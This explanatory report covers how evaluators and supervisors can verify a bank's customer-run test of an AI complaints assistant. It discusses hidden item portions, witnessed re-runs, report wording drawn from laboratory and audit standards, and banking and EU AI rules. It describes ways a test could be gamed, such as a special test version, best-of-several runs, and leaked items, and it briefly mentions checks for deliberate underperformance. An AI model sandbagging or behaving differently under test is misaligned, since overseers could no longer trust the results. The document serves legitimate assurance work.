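| Use a special version for the test | Messages sent from ordinary customer accounts | Any check made only during the test session |

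The bank does not need secure hardware or mathematical proofs to cover most of this table. It can run most of the items under a witness while the evaluator runs a hidden portion:

1. The evaluator draws 100 of the 400 items at random and keeps them. It registers the plan and the hash of all 400, and the bank sends the hash of its configuration.
2. On the day, the evaluator releases the other 300. Bank staff run them once, with the supplier's logging switched on, while a witness watches and notes the hash of the answer file.
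3. The evaluator sends the hidden 100 to the same configuration itself.
4. The evaluator picks 60 of the bank's 300 items and has them run again in front of the witness, with nine more attempts for any reported pass that now fails.
5. The evaluator marks all the replies and compares the two pass rates.

Splitting the 400 makes sense only when the evaluator can't easily send them all, for example because the bank limits outside requests. At 50 a day, sending the hidden portion takes two days, while sending all 400 would take eight. Both portions have to come from the same pool, so the comparison should leave out any of the bank's 300 that are real letters the evaluator may not see.

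Suppose 285 of the bank's 300 replies pass (95 per cent). If the true pass rate is the same in both portions, the gap between the observed pass rates has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, by the same calculation as for SecureBio's unseen tasks. The evaluator can therefore ask for an explanation if 90 or fewer of the hidden 100 pass. An honest bank with a true rate of 95 per cent would have to explain its result 2.8 per cent of the time. If the assistant's true rate on unseen items were 87 per cent, the evaluator would ask for an explanation 85 per cent of the time.

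The hidden portion can detect a gap of about eight points, which might arise if the bank had seen its 300 items early and tuned the assistant to them. It would detect a two-point gap, between 95 and 93 per cent, only 16 per cent of the time. Hiding 200 items instead of 100 would reduce the detectable gap only to about seven points, and reliably detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,700 items in each portion.

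The re-run has to catch small frauds, and it is more likely to do so here than before. The bank still needs 380 passes overall. An assistant with a true pass rate of 93 per cent will pass about 93 of the 100 hidden items, so the bank has to report 287 passes on its own 300, where the assistant earned 279. The eight rewritten replies are now among 300 items instead of 400, so re-running 60 of those items catches at least one about 84 per cent of the time, again assuming that the assistant always fails those eight items.

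The registered plan should set out what happens if a check fails, because the parties are unlikely to agree on it afterwards. For example, the evaluator could re-run all 300 items if one reply fails all ten attempts, and request the supplier's logs if there is a gap between the pass rates. A bank that sends every test account to a special version of the assistant would pass all five steps, so the evaluator should also write to the live assistant from a few ordinary customer accounts in the same week.

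## What can the evaluator's report claim under each arrangement?

Suppose the evaluator marks 384 of 400 replies from the bank's assistant as acceptable, four more than the pass mark requires. It could write "the assistant passed" whether bank staff ran the test alone, ran it in front of a witness or let the evaluator run it. A supervisor who read only those words would not know which arrangement was used, and might assume the evaluator had done more than it did.

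Standards for laboratories and accountants already tie the wording of a conclusion to the work behind it, and some people who assess AI have started to borrow from them. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) based the report template in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* on accounting practice, and tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing-allocation tool.

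### The sample as received

Testing laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), covers their competence, impartiality and consistency. IECEx, a certification scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, reproduces the standard's reporting rules in a checklist.

Under clause 7.8.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except what the customer supplied. It must identify the customer's data and add a disclaimer if they could affect the validity of the results. If the customer took the sample, the laboratory must state that the results apply to the sample as received. For example, if a water company fills a bottle and posts it to a laboratory, the laboratory can report how much lead is in the bottle but not how much is in the reservoir. NIST's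 *ISO\IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) gives no equivalent for this clause in the 2005 edition.

In a customer-run test, the evaluator can vouch for its scoring of the returned file but not for how the bank produced the replies, just as a laboratory can vouch for its analysis of a sample but not for how the customer collected it. The same limit applies in a weaker form when the evaluator sends the prompts, because the bank prepared the test copy. UKAS (2023), Britain's accreditation body, has a policy on "deviating" chemical and biological samples, whose condition on arrival puts the result in doubt. A file with gaps in its item numbers is a fair equivalent, and the evaluator should comment on the gaps as well as score the rest.

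Every test report must also state that the results relate only to the items tested. The bank might want to omit this statement from a report for its supervisor, but an accredited laboratory could not agree to that. According to *Question on Reporting*, by European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, the statement must appear even if the customer has waived it in writing.

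A laboratory that declares a pass must document the decision rule that turns its measurement into a pass or a fail, and must consider how often that rule would pass a bad product or fail a good one. On fresh items, the bank's rule would pass an assistant with a true rate of 93 per cent about one time in fifteen, as calculated earlier, and would fail one at exactly 95 per cent about 44 per cent of the time. If the customer or a regulation prescribed the rule, the laboratory need not consider these risks further, so the evaluator should state who chose the pass mark.

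### Assurance, or findings only

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the equivalent rules for accountants. Its *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2022) defines two levels of assurance for conclusions about anything other than past financial accounts. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states an opinion positively, for example that the assistant met the pass mark. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk and reports only whether anything suggested a problem. AuditXYZ's short guide, *ISAE 3000*, gives the wording as "nothing has come to our attention". An evaluator that had looked at a single reply could truthfully write that too, so the words mean little without a list of the checks.

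The evaluator can sometimes use positive wording even when the bank ran the test. According to IAS Plus' *IAASB issues standard on a broad range of assurance engagements*, the standard's specific requirements are for *attestation* engagements, and accountants can adapt them to *direct* ones. In an attestation engagement, the accountant checks a measurement somebody else made, whereas in a direct engagement the accountant does the measuring. Companies draw up their own accounts, and auditors still give positive opinions on them, because an auditor can ask the company's bank to confirm a balance and watch staff count the stock. An evaluator can likewise ask the model supplier how many requests it received, and have the bank run some items again in front of a witness. If it can't get that evidence, it has to weaken its wording.

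Accountants can also report findings without drawing a conclusion. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) calls this an *agreed-upon procedures* engagement. The accountant and the client agree on a list of procedures, the accountant carries them out and reports the factual results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose, and the accountant must decline the work if aware that they do not. The accountant does not always have to be independent, but the terms of the engagement must state whether independence is required. According to IAASB's web page on ISRS 4400 (Revised), regulators, funding bodies and creditors use such reports.

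Some of the work on a customer-run test fits this format well. Anyone can verify findings such as "the file contained 400 replies" and "the hash of the configuration matched the one the bank sent on 2 March". The standard excludes procedures and findings that are open to varying interpretations, so "the apology was good enough" would not qualify. The evaluator could therefore list its checks as findings and report its marks separately, with the marking rules.

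The evaluator should not write "in accordance with ISRS 4400" just because it copied the format. The standard is for accountants, and nobody may claim to follow it without meeting all its relevant requirements. A bank that wants such a report could hire an accounting firm, which could use the AI evaluator as its expert. The firm would have to judge the evaluator's competence and objectivity. The IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts in both standards, effective 15 December 2026.

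### Electrical tests at the manufacturer's premises

The closest precedent for a customer-run AI test comes from electrical goods. The IECEE, an international certification scheme, lets manufacturers test products in their own laboratories and labels the results by how much of the testing an outsider observed. A national certification body (the certifier) issues the certificate, usually working with a testing laboratory. The table combines the stages in IECEE's *Utilization of Customers' Testing Facilities* (2019) with the rules on which reports Australia's Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS) accepts.

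| Stage | Who runs the tests | What the certifier or laboratory watches | Who approves the test report | Accepted by EESS for complete equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory staff, at the manufacturer's premises | Does not apply | Laboratory | Yes |
| 2 | Manufacturer | Every test | Certifier or laboratory | Yes |
| 3 | Manufacturer | Parts of each test programme | Manufacturer, certifier or laboratory | No |
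| 4 | Manufacturer | Parts of some test programmes | Manufacturer | No |

The certifier reviews and signs the certificate at every stage, and may first ask for a sample and repeat tests. The IECEE gives these certificates the same status as those based on a laboratory's own tests, but EESS disagrees. EESS's *IECEE CB test reports acceptance* (2023) explains that its certification rests on test reports that are independent of the manufacturer's own results. EESS's *Acceptance of components listed in IECEE CB test reports* (2025) makes an exception for components tested at Stage 3, because the finished equipment still undergoes its own safety tests with the component inside.

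EESS can make this distinction only because the reports show who did what. If one report mixes stages, it has to show which type of testing applied to each test. A report form from SGS Taiwan (2025), a testing laboratory, has separate spaces for the location and for the people who ran, witnessed and approved the tests. An AI evaluator could copy this layout. If the bank ran 300 items in front of a witness and the evaluator sent the other 100, the report would give two scores with two sets of signatures.

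Manufacturers can reach Stage 3 only after five complete test programmes or two years at Stage 2, and Stage 4 only after at least five more programmes. At both stages they must also take part in available proficiency tests, which compare their results with those of other laboratories. The bank has little reason to seek either stage, since its 400 complaints take about ten minutes to run and watching all of them takes hardly any longer than watching some.

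A witness can confirm less at the bank than at an electrical test, where the product is in plain view, because they can't see which model is answering. The IECEE's rules on video are therefore worth copying. Under those rules, a certifier may watch a test by live video only after somebody has assessed the site in person, and video may not be the certifier's only form of supervision.

### The AI Assurance Levels

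Brundage and colleagues propose a similar ladder of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers.

| Level | What the auditor does and sees | What it can still miss | Readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Works for a few weeks to a few months; runs its own tests over an API on several versions, with filters on and off; sees the model's reasoning and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
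| AAL-2, moderate | Works for months with grey-box access; interviews staff, repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the tested model is the one in use | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas it did not sample | Expected by mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, with white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | Deception that involves several parties or tampered monitoring | Very difficult today; several million dollars a year |
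| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with hardware attestation, several independently chosen teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in cryptography | Infeasible today; several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

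They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say some very recent reviews of frontier systems have reached it. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol probably has too. Anthropic's October arrangement with METR looks closer to AAL-2.

The wording of the conclusion again depends on the work the auditor did. The sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week test over an API found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. For AAL-2, the auditor states positively that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release rules.

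The bank's evaluator should not put an AAL on its report. The levels rate audits of whole companies, and even AAL-1 assumes the auditor runs its own tests, so a test run by bank staff falls below the scale. A test run by the evaluator would also fall short, because only the supplier can provide several versions of the model. The names are also confusing, since AAL-1 is called "limited assurance" although Brundage and colleagues accept that such a review would not count as an audit under some standards elsewhere. The bank's security staff may also already use AAL for "Authenticator Assurance Level", which rates login methods.

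### Three wordings for the bank

The wordings below report the same score, so they differ only because the evaluator did different work. Annex A is the description of the configuration. If bank staff ran the test alone, the evaluator could write:

> The bank's staff ran our 400 test complaints on 4 March and sent us the replies. We marked 384 as acceptable, and the pass mark was 380. The bank told us that it used the configuration in Annex A, ran the test once and did not alter the replies. We did not check these statements. Our marks apply to the replies as we received them, and we draw no conclusion about the assistant.

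If a witness was present:

> The bank's staff ran our 400 test complaints on 4 March in front of our witness, and received them only when the run began. We marked 384 of the 400 replies as acceptable, and the pass mark was 380. Our witness checked that the files listed in Annex A matched those the bank had registered on 2 March, and watched the bank run 60 of the complaints again. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the replies came from a different configuration or that anyone had altered them. We did not check whether customers get the same configuration.

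If the evaluator sent the prompts:

> On 4 March we sent 400 test complaints, once each, to a copy of the assistant that the bank had prepared. We marked 384 replies as acceptable, so the copy met the pass mark of 380. We are 95 per cent confident that it would give acceptable replies to between 93.6 and 97.7 per cent of similar complaints. The bank told us that the copy used the configuration in Annex A. We did not check whether customers get the same configuration.

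The opening sentences differ in who did the work. In two, the bank "ran" the test, and in the third, the evaluator "sent" the complaints.

The statements about the configuration differ because a witness can compare the files with the registered ones, while an evaluator with an ordinary account sees only replies. An evaluator-run test can therefore be weaker evidence of the configuration than a witnessed one. The evaluator can fix this by having somebody compare the files before the test starts, then replacing its statement about the configuration with what that person found.

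In the first case, the evaluator has only the bank's word for the number of runs. In the second, witnessed case, the late release of the complaints rules out earlier attempts, but the bank could still have run several copies of the assistant at once. In the third, the evaluator knows that it sent each complaint once. The sentence about altered replies also changes. In the witnessed case, the evaluator can report that it found no sign of alteration in the 60 repeats. In the third, the sentence is unnecessary because the replies came straight to the evaluator.

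The first wording gives no conclusion, the second a negative one and the third a positive one. Only the third states that the system met the pass mark. The other two give the score and the pass mark and leave the comparison to the reader. Only the third includes a range, because the calculation allows for chance in a single honest run and would mislead if the bank had reported the best of ten runs. If the supplier's count of requests confirms that there was only one run, the evaluator can add the range to the witnessed version and state the pass there too.

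The evaluator can truthfully report that the copy met the pass mark, but not that the assistant answers at least 95 per cent of complaints acceptably, because the range includes rates below 95 per cent. The evaluator would need 388 acceptable replies to support the second claim.

The second and third wordings each include a sentence about what customers get. The first doesn't need one because it draws no conclusion that a reader could apply to customers. The evaluator can replace the sentence about customers with actual results if it has also sent messages to the live assistant from ordinary accounts.

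When the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, it can confirm the configuration itself. But its verdict covers only that copy, and the evaluator should state that the customer's service may behave differently, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

The bank will want to quote the report's most flattering sentence. ISO/IEC 17025 suggests including a notice that nobody may reproduce only part of the report without the laboratory's approval. The IECEE also bars manufacturers from advertising that they are allowed to test in their own laboratories.

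### What every report should state

Whichever wording it uses, the evaluator should give the reader these facts:

- The full configuration, and which parts of it the evaluator confirmed itself.
- The dates of the registered plan, of each run and of the report.
- Who wrote the items, sent the prompts, recorded the replies and marked them, and where the test took place.
- The number of attempts at each item, and every run that anyone started, including crashed ones.
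- Exclusions, such as items that timed out or that the evaluator withdrew as faulty, with the score if all of them had counted as failures.
- Any access that the evaluator asked for and did not get, and the claim it had to drop as a result.
- Who paid, how much and when, and what other business the two organisations do together.
- The changes to the system that end the verdict's validity.

OpenAI adds that evaluators should explain how they checked for shortcuts, leaked items, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases affected the score. It also wants them to count the samples that a model's refusals spoiled. At the bank, an assistant's refusal to discuss a genuine complaint counts as a bad reply rather than a spoiled sample.

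Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The bank has good reason not to show the weights of a model it rents, but it would struggle to justify refusing to switch off its own filter for an afternoon.

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory issue a simplified report if the customer agrees, as long as the omitted information is readily available. A one-page summary for the bank's board could therefore leave out most of the list, but the supervisor should get all of it.

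### When the verdict lapses

A report that the evaluator marked 384 replies as acceptable on 4 March will remain true, but whether it still describes the assistant in June depends on what the bank and its supplier have changed since. Laboratories are also careful about implying how long a result will hold. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a calibration certificate may not recommend when to recalibrate an instrument unless the customer has agreed to it.

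A supervisor needs more than a historical record, though. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when one of them fails, which may happen within days or weeks. They mention changes that look minor, such as a new tool, a looser filter or a different routing rule for some users. For the bank, the evaluator could write:

> This verdict covers only the configuration in Annex A. It lapses on 4 March next year, or earlier if the model version changes, the assistant gains a tool or a data source, or the bank rewrites its instructions or loosens its filter.

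The end date is there because customers change too. A new fee could bring complaints unlike any of the 400, even if nobody had changed the assistant.

Smaller changes do not always require a full test. If the bank corrects a paragraph in its complaints policy, the evaluator could send 100 new complaints and extend the verdict if more than 90 replies are acceptable. Like the hidden portion of 100 items, this check would usually catch a fall of eight points but miss a fall of two. Small falls from successive changes could therefore add up unnoticed, so the contract should limit how many short tests can be run before another full test.

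The supplier can also change its hosted model without telling the bank, so their contract should require notice. In case the supplier doesn't give it, the bank can send the same 50 practice complaints every week and tell the evaluator if the number of acceptable replies drops sharply.

An evaluator's own mistake can also invalidate a verdict. When a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 finds that its work did not follow its procedures, it must analyse the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify the customer and recall the work. A reissued report must refer to the original and clearly identify any changes. If the bank's evaluator discovers in June that its script had cut off long complaints before sending them, it should re-mark or repeat the affected items and send the corrected report to everyone who received the first one, including the supervisor.

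## What testing evidence do supervisors accept?

The bank's supervisor must decide how much weight to give the evaluator's report. The rules differ on who may run the tests and how independent the testers must be, but none of the authorities below accepts an outside verdict in place of the firm's own responsibility for its systems. An outside test can be evidence that the bank has met that responsibility, and in a few cases the law requires one.

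| Rules | Who may run the tests | What independence means | If the supplier withholds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance on models, April 2026 | The bank or an outsider | Enough distance to be objective, and enough standing to force changes | The bank still has to understand and monitor the product |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI, October 2026 | The institution, in proportion to the risk | In the draft, records that an independent party could follow | Extra controls; if they are not enough, consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service |
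| EU rules on simulated cyber attacks | The firm's own staff with approval, but outsiders every third time; only outsiders at the largest banks | No conflicts of interest, checked by the authority | The firm has to secure the supplier's participation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider itself for most uses; an approved assessment body for some biometric systems | The body has no stake in the system and sells the provider no advice | The body can refuse a certificate |
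| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission weighs an expert's recent ties to developers | Fines |

The authorities wrote few of these rules with chat assistants in mind, so we often have to infer how the rules apply to the bank's 400 complaints.

### The American guidance on models

American bank supervisors first issued joint guidance on the risks of models in 2011, mainly with statistical models in mind, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The OCC sent the new guidance to its banks with a bulletin, OCC's *Model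 Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew the 2011 version and three other documents.

The agencies expect a bank to *validate* a model, normally before first using it. Validation mainly involves assessing the model's design, assumptions and development tests, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, such as how many borrowers defaulted. Afterwards, the bank keeps monitoring the model because customers and markets change.

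Under the guidance, a validator has to provide *effective challenge*, which takes the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. In 2011 the agencies said that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using the model and should have no stake in the result. The 2026 text is looser: it lists badly aligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict to manage, but it makes the quality of validation depend on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff.

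A bank employee can therefore count as independent here, although the ISO/IEC definitions would call the same work first-party. An outside evaluator may find it harder to provide every part of effective challenge. It can report 24 bad replies, but somebody inside the bank needs the authority to delay the launch until the bank has fixed them.

The guidance also covers products that a bank buys. The agencies call validating these products an important element of risk management and allow "internal or outside parties" to do it. They say the same principles apply even though the seller may not share the code, data or methods that a bank would have for its own model. The bank should learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, monitor the results, and document and justify any changes it makes for its own use.

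The section does not cover what a bank should do if the seller reveals too little. Under the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, the bank should document what it could not find out, understand the resulting risk and consider ways to reduce it. A bank in this position therefore tends to spend less effort studying the design and more measuring results. An outside test that only sends questions and reads answers can help with that, though that level of access limits what the test can show.

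The guidance settles little about the bank's assistant, because a footnote excludes generative AI, which includes any assistant built on a language model, and agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions on their own. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

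An American bank therefore can't truthfully report that its assistant was validated "under SR 26-2", though parts of the assistant might still be covered. If the filter is a conventional classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is unsuitable, it is probably a "model" as the agencies define the term, but the language model whose replies it checks is not.

The agencies still expect a bank to manage the risk of a system the footnote excludes, and to use its existing risk practices to determine what controls the system needs. They can also still act over broken laws and unsafe or unsound practices. If a customer writes that somebody else made an electronic payment from her account, federal consumer law sets deadlines for the bank's investigation, and the assistant's test result of 384 correct replies out of 400 doesn't change them.

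The agencies excluded these systems because they are novel and changing quickly. That is a fair reason not to write detailed rules, but most of the guidance's general principles are broad enough that they would fit a chat assistant unchanged. For now, banks and examiners have no agreed benchmark for testing these systems. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request gathers views from banks and the public but does not itself create duties.

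### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents.

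The guidelines take effect in two stages. From 7 October 2027, institutions should meet the expectations on oversight by the board and senior management, keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess the risk of each. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, human oversight, third-party AI, staff and technology, though The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives 8 October 2028. A Singaporean bank could therefore run a complaints assistant for nearly two more years before the guidelines on testing applied to it.

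The evidence needed depends largely on how the bank classifies the assistant. MAS considers basic policies, such as a ban on entering clients' information, enough for uses where poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the company, its customers or others. Its examples include proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings. An assistant that tells customers whether they will get their money back seems to need more than basic policies, but probably less scrutiny than credit decisions and insurance underwriting, which MAS expects to be scrutinised most strictly.

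None of the published accounts suggests that MAS requires outsiders to run the tests. The institution is responsible for them, and their depth depends on the risk. The November 2025 draft is clearest about what independence means. Under that draft, as the law firm Hogan Lovells describes it in *From principles to practice*, institutions should document development well enough for an independent party, such as a reviewer or auditor, to understand the system and its results and potentially replicate them.

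If the final text kept that expectation, the records would matter more than who sent the prompts. Bank staff could meet it with their own test if they kept the full configuration, every transcript and the marking rules, while an evaluator could fall short if it had destroyed its transcripts and kept its rules secret, even from the reviewer.

MAS is more specific than the American agencies about suppliers that withhold information. Before choosing a third party's tool, an institution should consider how transparent and explainable the model is, and how the institution would respond if the model behaved unexpectedly. *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, adds that institutions should get sufficient assurance from suppliers and use compensating controls where it falls short. If the risk is still higher than the institution is willing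 to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

If the model's supplier won't say which tests it repeats when it updates the model, the bank can first test more often itself and have a person check every reply that promises money. If that is not enough, it can restrict the assistant to questions about procedure, and if the risk is still too high, it can change supplier. An outside test helps with the first step but doesn't transfer the bank's accountability. MAS says institutions remain accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop, operate or provide.

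Hogan Lovells described the draft as non-binding but thought MAS would probably look at AI governance during routine inspections. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about agents.

### When a bank's own testers are enough

The most exact rule on internal and external testers comes from cyber security. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which also governs banks' contracts with technology suppliers, authorities select certain financial firms for *threat-led penetration testing*. Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, describes this in *Digital operational resilience testing* as a controlled imitation of real attackers' methods on a firm's critical live systems. Such a test would not measure whether the bank's assistant writes good replies, but it raises the same problem, because a firm with an interest in the result may want to run the test itself.

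Article 26 of the act, reproduced in the compliance firm Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires a selected firm to carry out a test at least every three years, unless its authority changes the frequency. The firm may use its own staff but must hire outside testers for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant, broadly those with more than €30 billion in assets, may use only outside testers.

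A smaller bank that is tested once every three years, with outside testers only every third time, could go nine years between outside tests. That may be tolerable for the security of a payments network, where the authority follows every test closely, but it would be a very long time for an AI assistant whose underlying model can change several times a year.

The EU's reason for allowing insiders at all is practical. Recital 61 of the act, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition, refers to taking advantage of resources that companies already have. The firm has to meet conditions in return, some from Article 27 (Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*) and some from the detailed standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025):

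- The authority has approved the use of internal testers, and has verified that the firm has enough dedicated resources and avoids conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test.
- The team has a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in its group, for the previous 12 months.
- The firm has a written policy on its testers' competence, training and possible conflicts of interest.
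- The firm discloses its use of internal testers when it starts the test, in the testers' report and in the summary for the authority.
- The provider of the threat intelligence comes from outside the firm.

The 12-month condition presumably stops a firm from hiring a tester for a few weeks and calling him an insider.

The condition on threat intelligence comes closest to the customer-run AI test. The intelligence provider studies the firm, identifies who might attack it and proposes scenarios. The firm's *control team*, the few employees who manage the test, picks at least three scenarios, and the testers turn them into a plan of attack. So an outsider shapes the attack even when insiders carry it out. An evaluator that writes 400 complaints for bank staff to run has a similar role but more control, because the bank can't leave any of them out.

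The Commission also counts a test run jointly by internal and external testers as an internal test. By the same logic, a test in which bank staff ran 300 items and the evaluator sent another 100 would count as customer-run, even if the 100 were a useful check. This is only an analogy, since DORA doesn't cover such tests, but it gives a supervisor a precedent for refusing to treat a mixed test as external.

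Independence under DORA depends on the authority as well as the testers, and the authority is involved at more points than a third party would be under a private contract between a bank and its evaluator. The financial firm still selects and pays the testers, which creates a conflict of interest, but the authority assigns a test manager and at least one deputy. Before the firm signs a contract with outside testers, it has to show the test managers that the testers qualify, and the authority can stop it from going ahead. The authority also has to approve the scope, the intelligence report and the plan of attack, and the testers report to the test managers at least weekly.

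The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same firm during the test. One reason is that the tests are meant to help firms learn, and a firm may be more open with someone who will not soon be inspecting it.

Outside testers also need professional insurance, at least five references, a manager with five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. In exceptional circumstances a firm may hire testers who fall short, if it deals with the added risk and records how. Under a similar rule for AI evaluators, firms would probably use that exception often, since few evaluators could provide references from five earlier tests of banks' chat assistants.

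Under DORA, the test attack takes place on the live systems that customers use, and as few people as possible are told about it. The employees who defend the systems don't know, because the Commission explains that staff who knew of a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the outcome. An evaluator does much the same when it writes to the live assistant from ordinary customers' accounts.

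After the authority's notice, a firm has three months to submit its first documents and six to submit the scope. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, and the attack must last at least 12. The testers and defenders then have up to ten weeks to write their reports and replay the attack together, and the firm has eight more to submit its summary and repair plan. If everyone used the full time and the attack lasted the minimum, this thorough process would take about 60 weeks, not counting the authority's approvals, while an outside AI test often takes two to four weeks.

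Under DORA, a firm can't leave a critical system out of these tests just because a supplier runs it. If a supplier's systems are in scope, the firm must take the measures needed to ensure that the supplier takes part, and it remains fully responsible for complying with the act. Contracts for critical or important functions must also oblige the supplier to cooperate in the tests. A supplier that refused would therefore breach its contract, and the firm would still have to answer to the authority.

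Because a test can disrupt a supplier's other customers, the act allows *pooled testing*, in which several financial firms share one test of their common supplier. The supplier can hire the outside tester itself. One of the firms directs the work, and the test counts for all of them.

Pooled testing would suit AI models well, because banks that rent the same model might together get an evaluator deeper access than any of them could negotiate alone. DORA would cover such testing only for cyber security, and only if the model supported a critical or important function. In other cases, banks could still set up the same arrangement by contract.

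At the end, the authority issues an *attestation* confirming that the test followed the rules. Other EU authorities can then recognise the test, relying on the first authority's check, so a bank that operates in several countries need not repeat it in each. The attestation covers how the firm carried out the test, not whether the firm is secure.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

DORA applies to the bank because of the kind of institution it is, while the EU's AI Act applies according to what an AI system does. For most uses it classes as high-risk, the Act lets the provider assess its own system. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring software is a provider.

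Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding whether a person is creditworthy, pricing life and health insurance, and selecting job applicants. For these, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the act. No outside body takes part. The bank may hire an evaluator, but the evaluator's verdict has no special legal status.

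The bank's complaints assistant is probably not on the list, unless it also helps decide who gets credit. The act would still require the bank to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

A provider that assesses its own system still has to document its testing. The technical documentation must describe the testing procedures, the data, and the measures of accuracy and robustness, and include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider has to keep this documentation for ten years, and the authorities can ask for it. For credit scoring by a regulated bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. A signed report from an outside evaluator would fit easily into this file alongside the bank's own.

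Biometric systems that recognise people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer emotions from their faces or voices need an outside assessment, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. In that case, the provider may choose between internal control and outside assessment. Software that judges how angry a caller is from his voice would belong to this group, but an assistant that detects anger in the text of a letter would not, because the text contains no biometric data.

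The outside assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and may not do consultancy work that would compromise its independence. The provider chooses and pays the notified body, but must declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another. This prevents it from secretly hiring several assessors and showing only the most favourable result.

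Annex VII sets out how the body gathers its evidence:

1. It examines the technical documentation, including the provider's own tests, and gets full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them.
2. It can ask for more evidence or tell the provider to carry out further tests.
3. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it has to carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters.

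The procedure therefore starts with the customer's evidence and moves to the evaluator's only when there is a reason. This approach depends on the body recognising a bad test from the documents, which is hard if the provider filed only the best of several genuine runs.

A provider that refuses a notified body's request risks not getting its certificate, and without one it may not sell or use the system. A provider that has built its system on someone else's model also depends on that supplier for information. The act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. If a supplier's silence leaves the provider unable to answer questions about the model, the notified body can hardly certify the system.

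A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III, and a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment. The provider needs the certificate to sell the system, but takes responsibility for compliance itself when it signs a declaration of conformity.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the international law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes in the text. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Until then, a bank that shows its supervisor an "AI Act assessment" of its credit model is showing that it is preparing for the rules,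 not that it complies with them.

### The Commission's own tests

The rules for the bank's model supplier are already in force. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that from 2 August 2026 its AI Office could enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models that companies build assistants on. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

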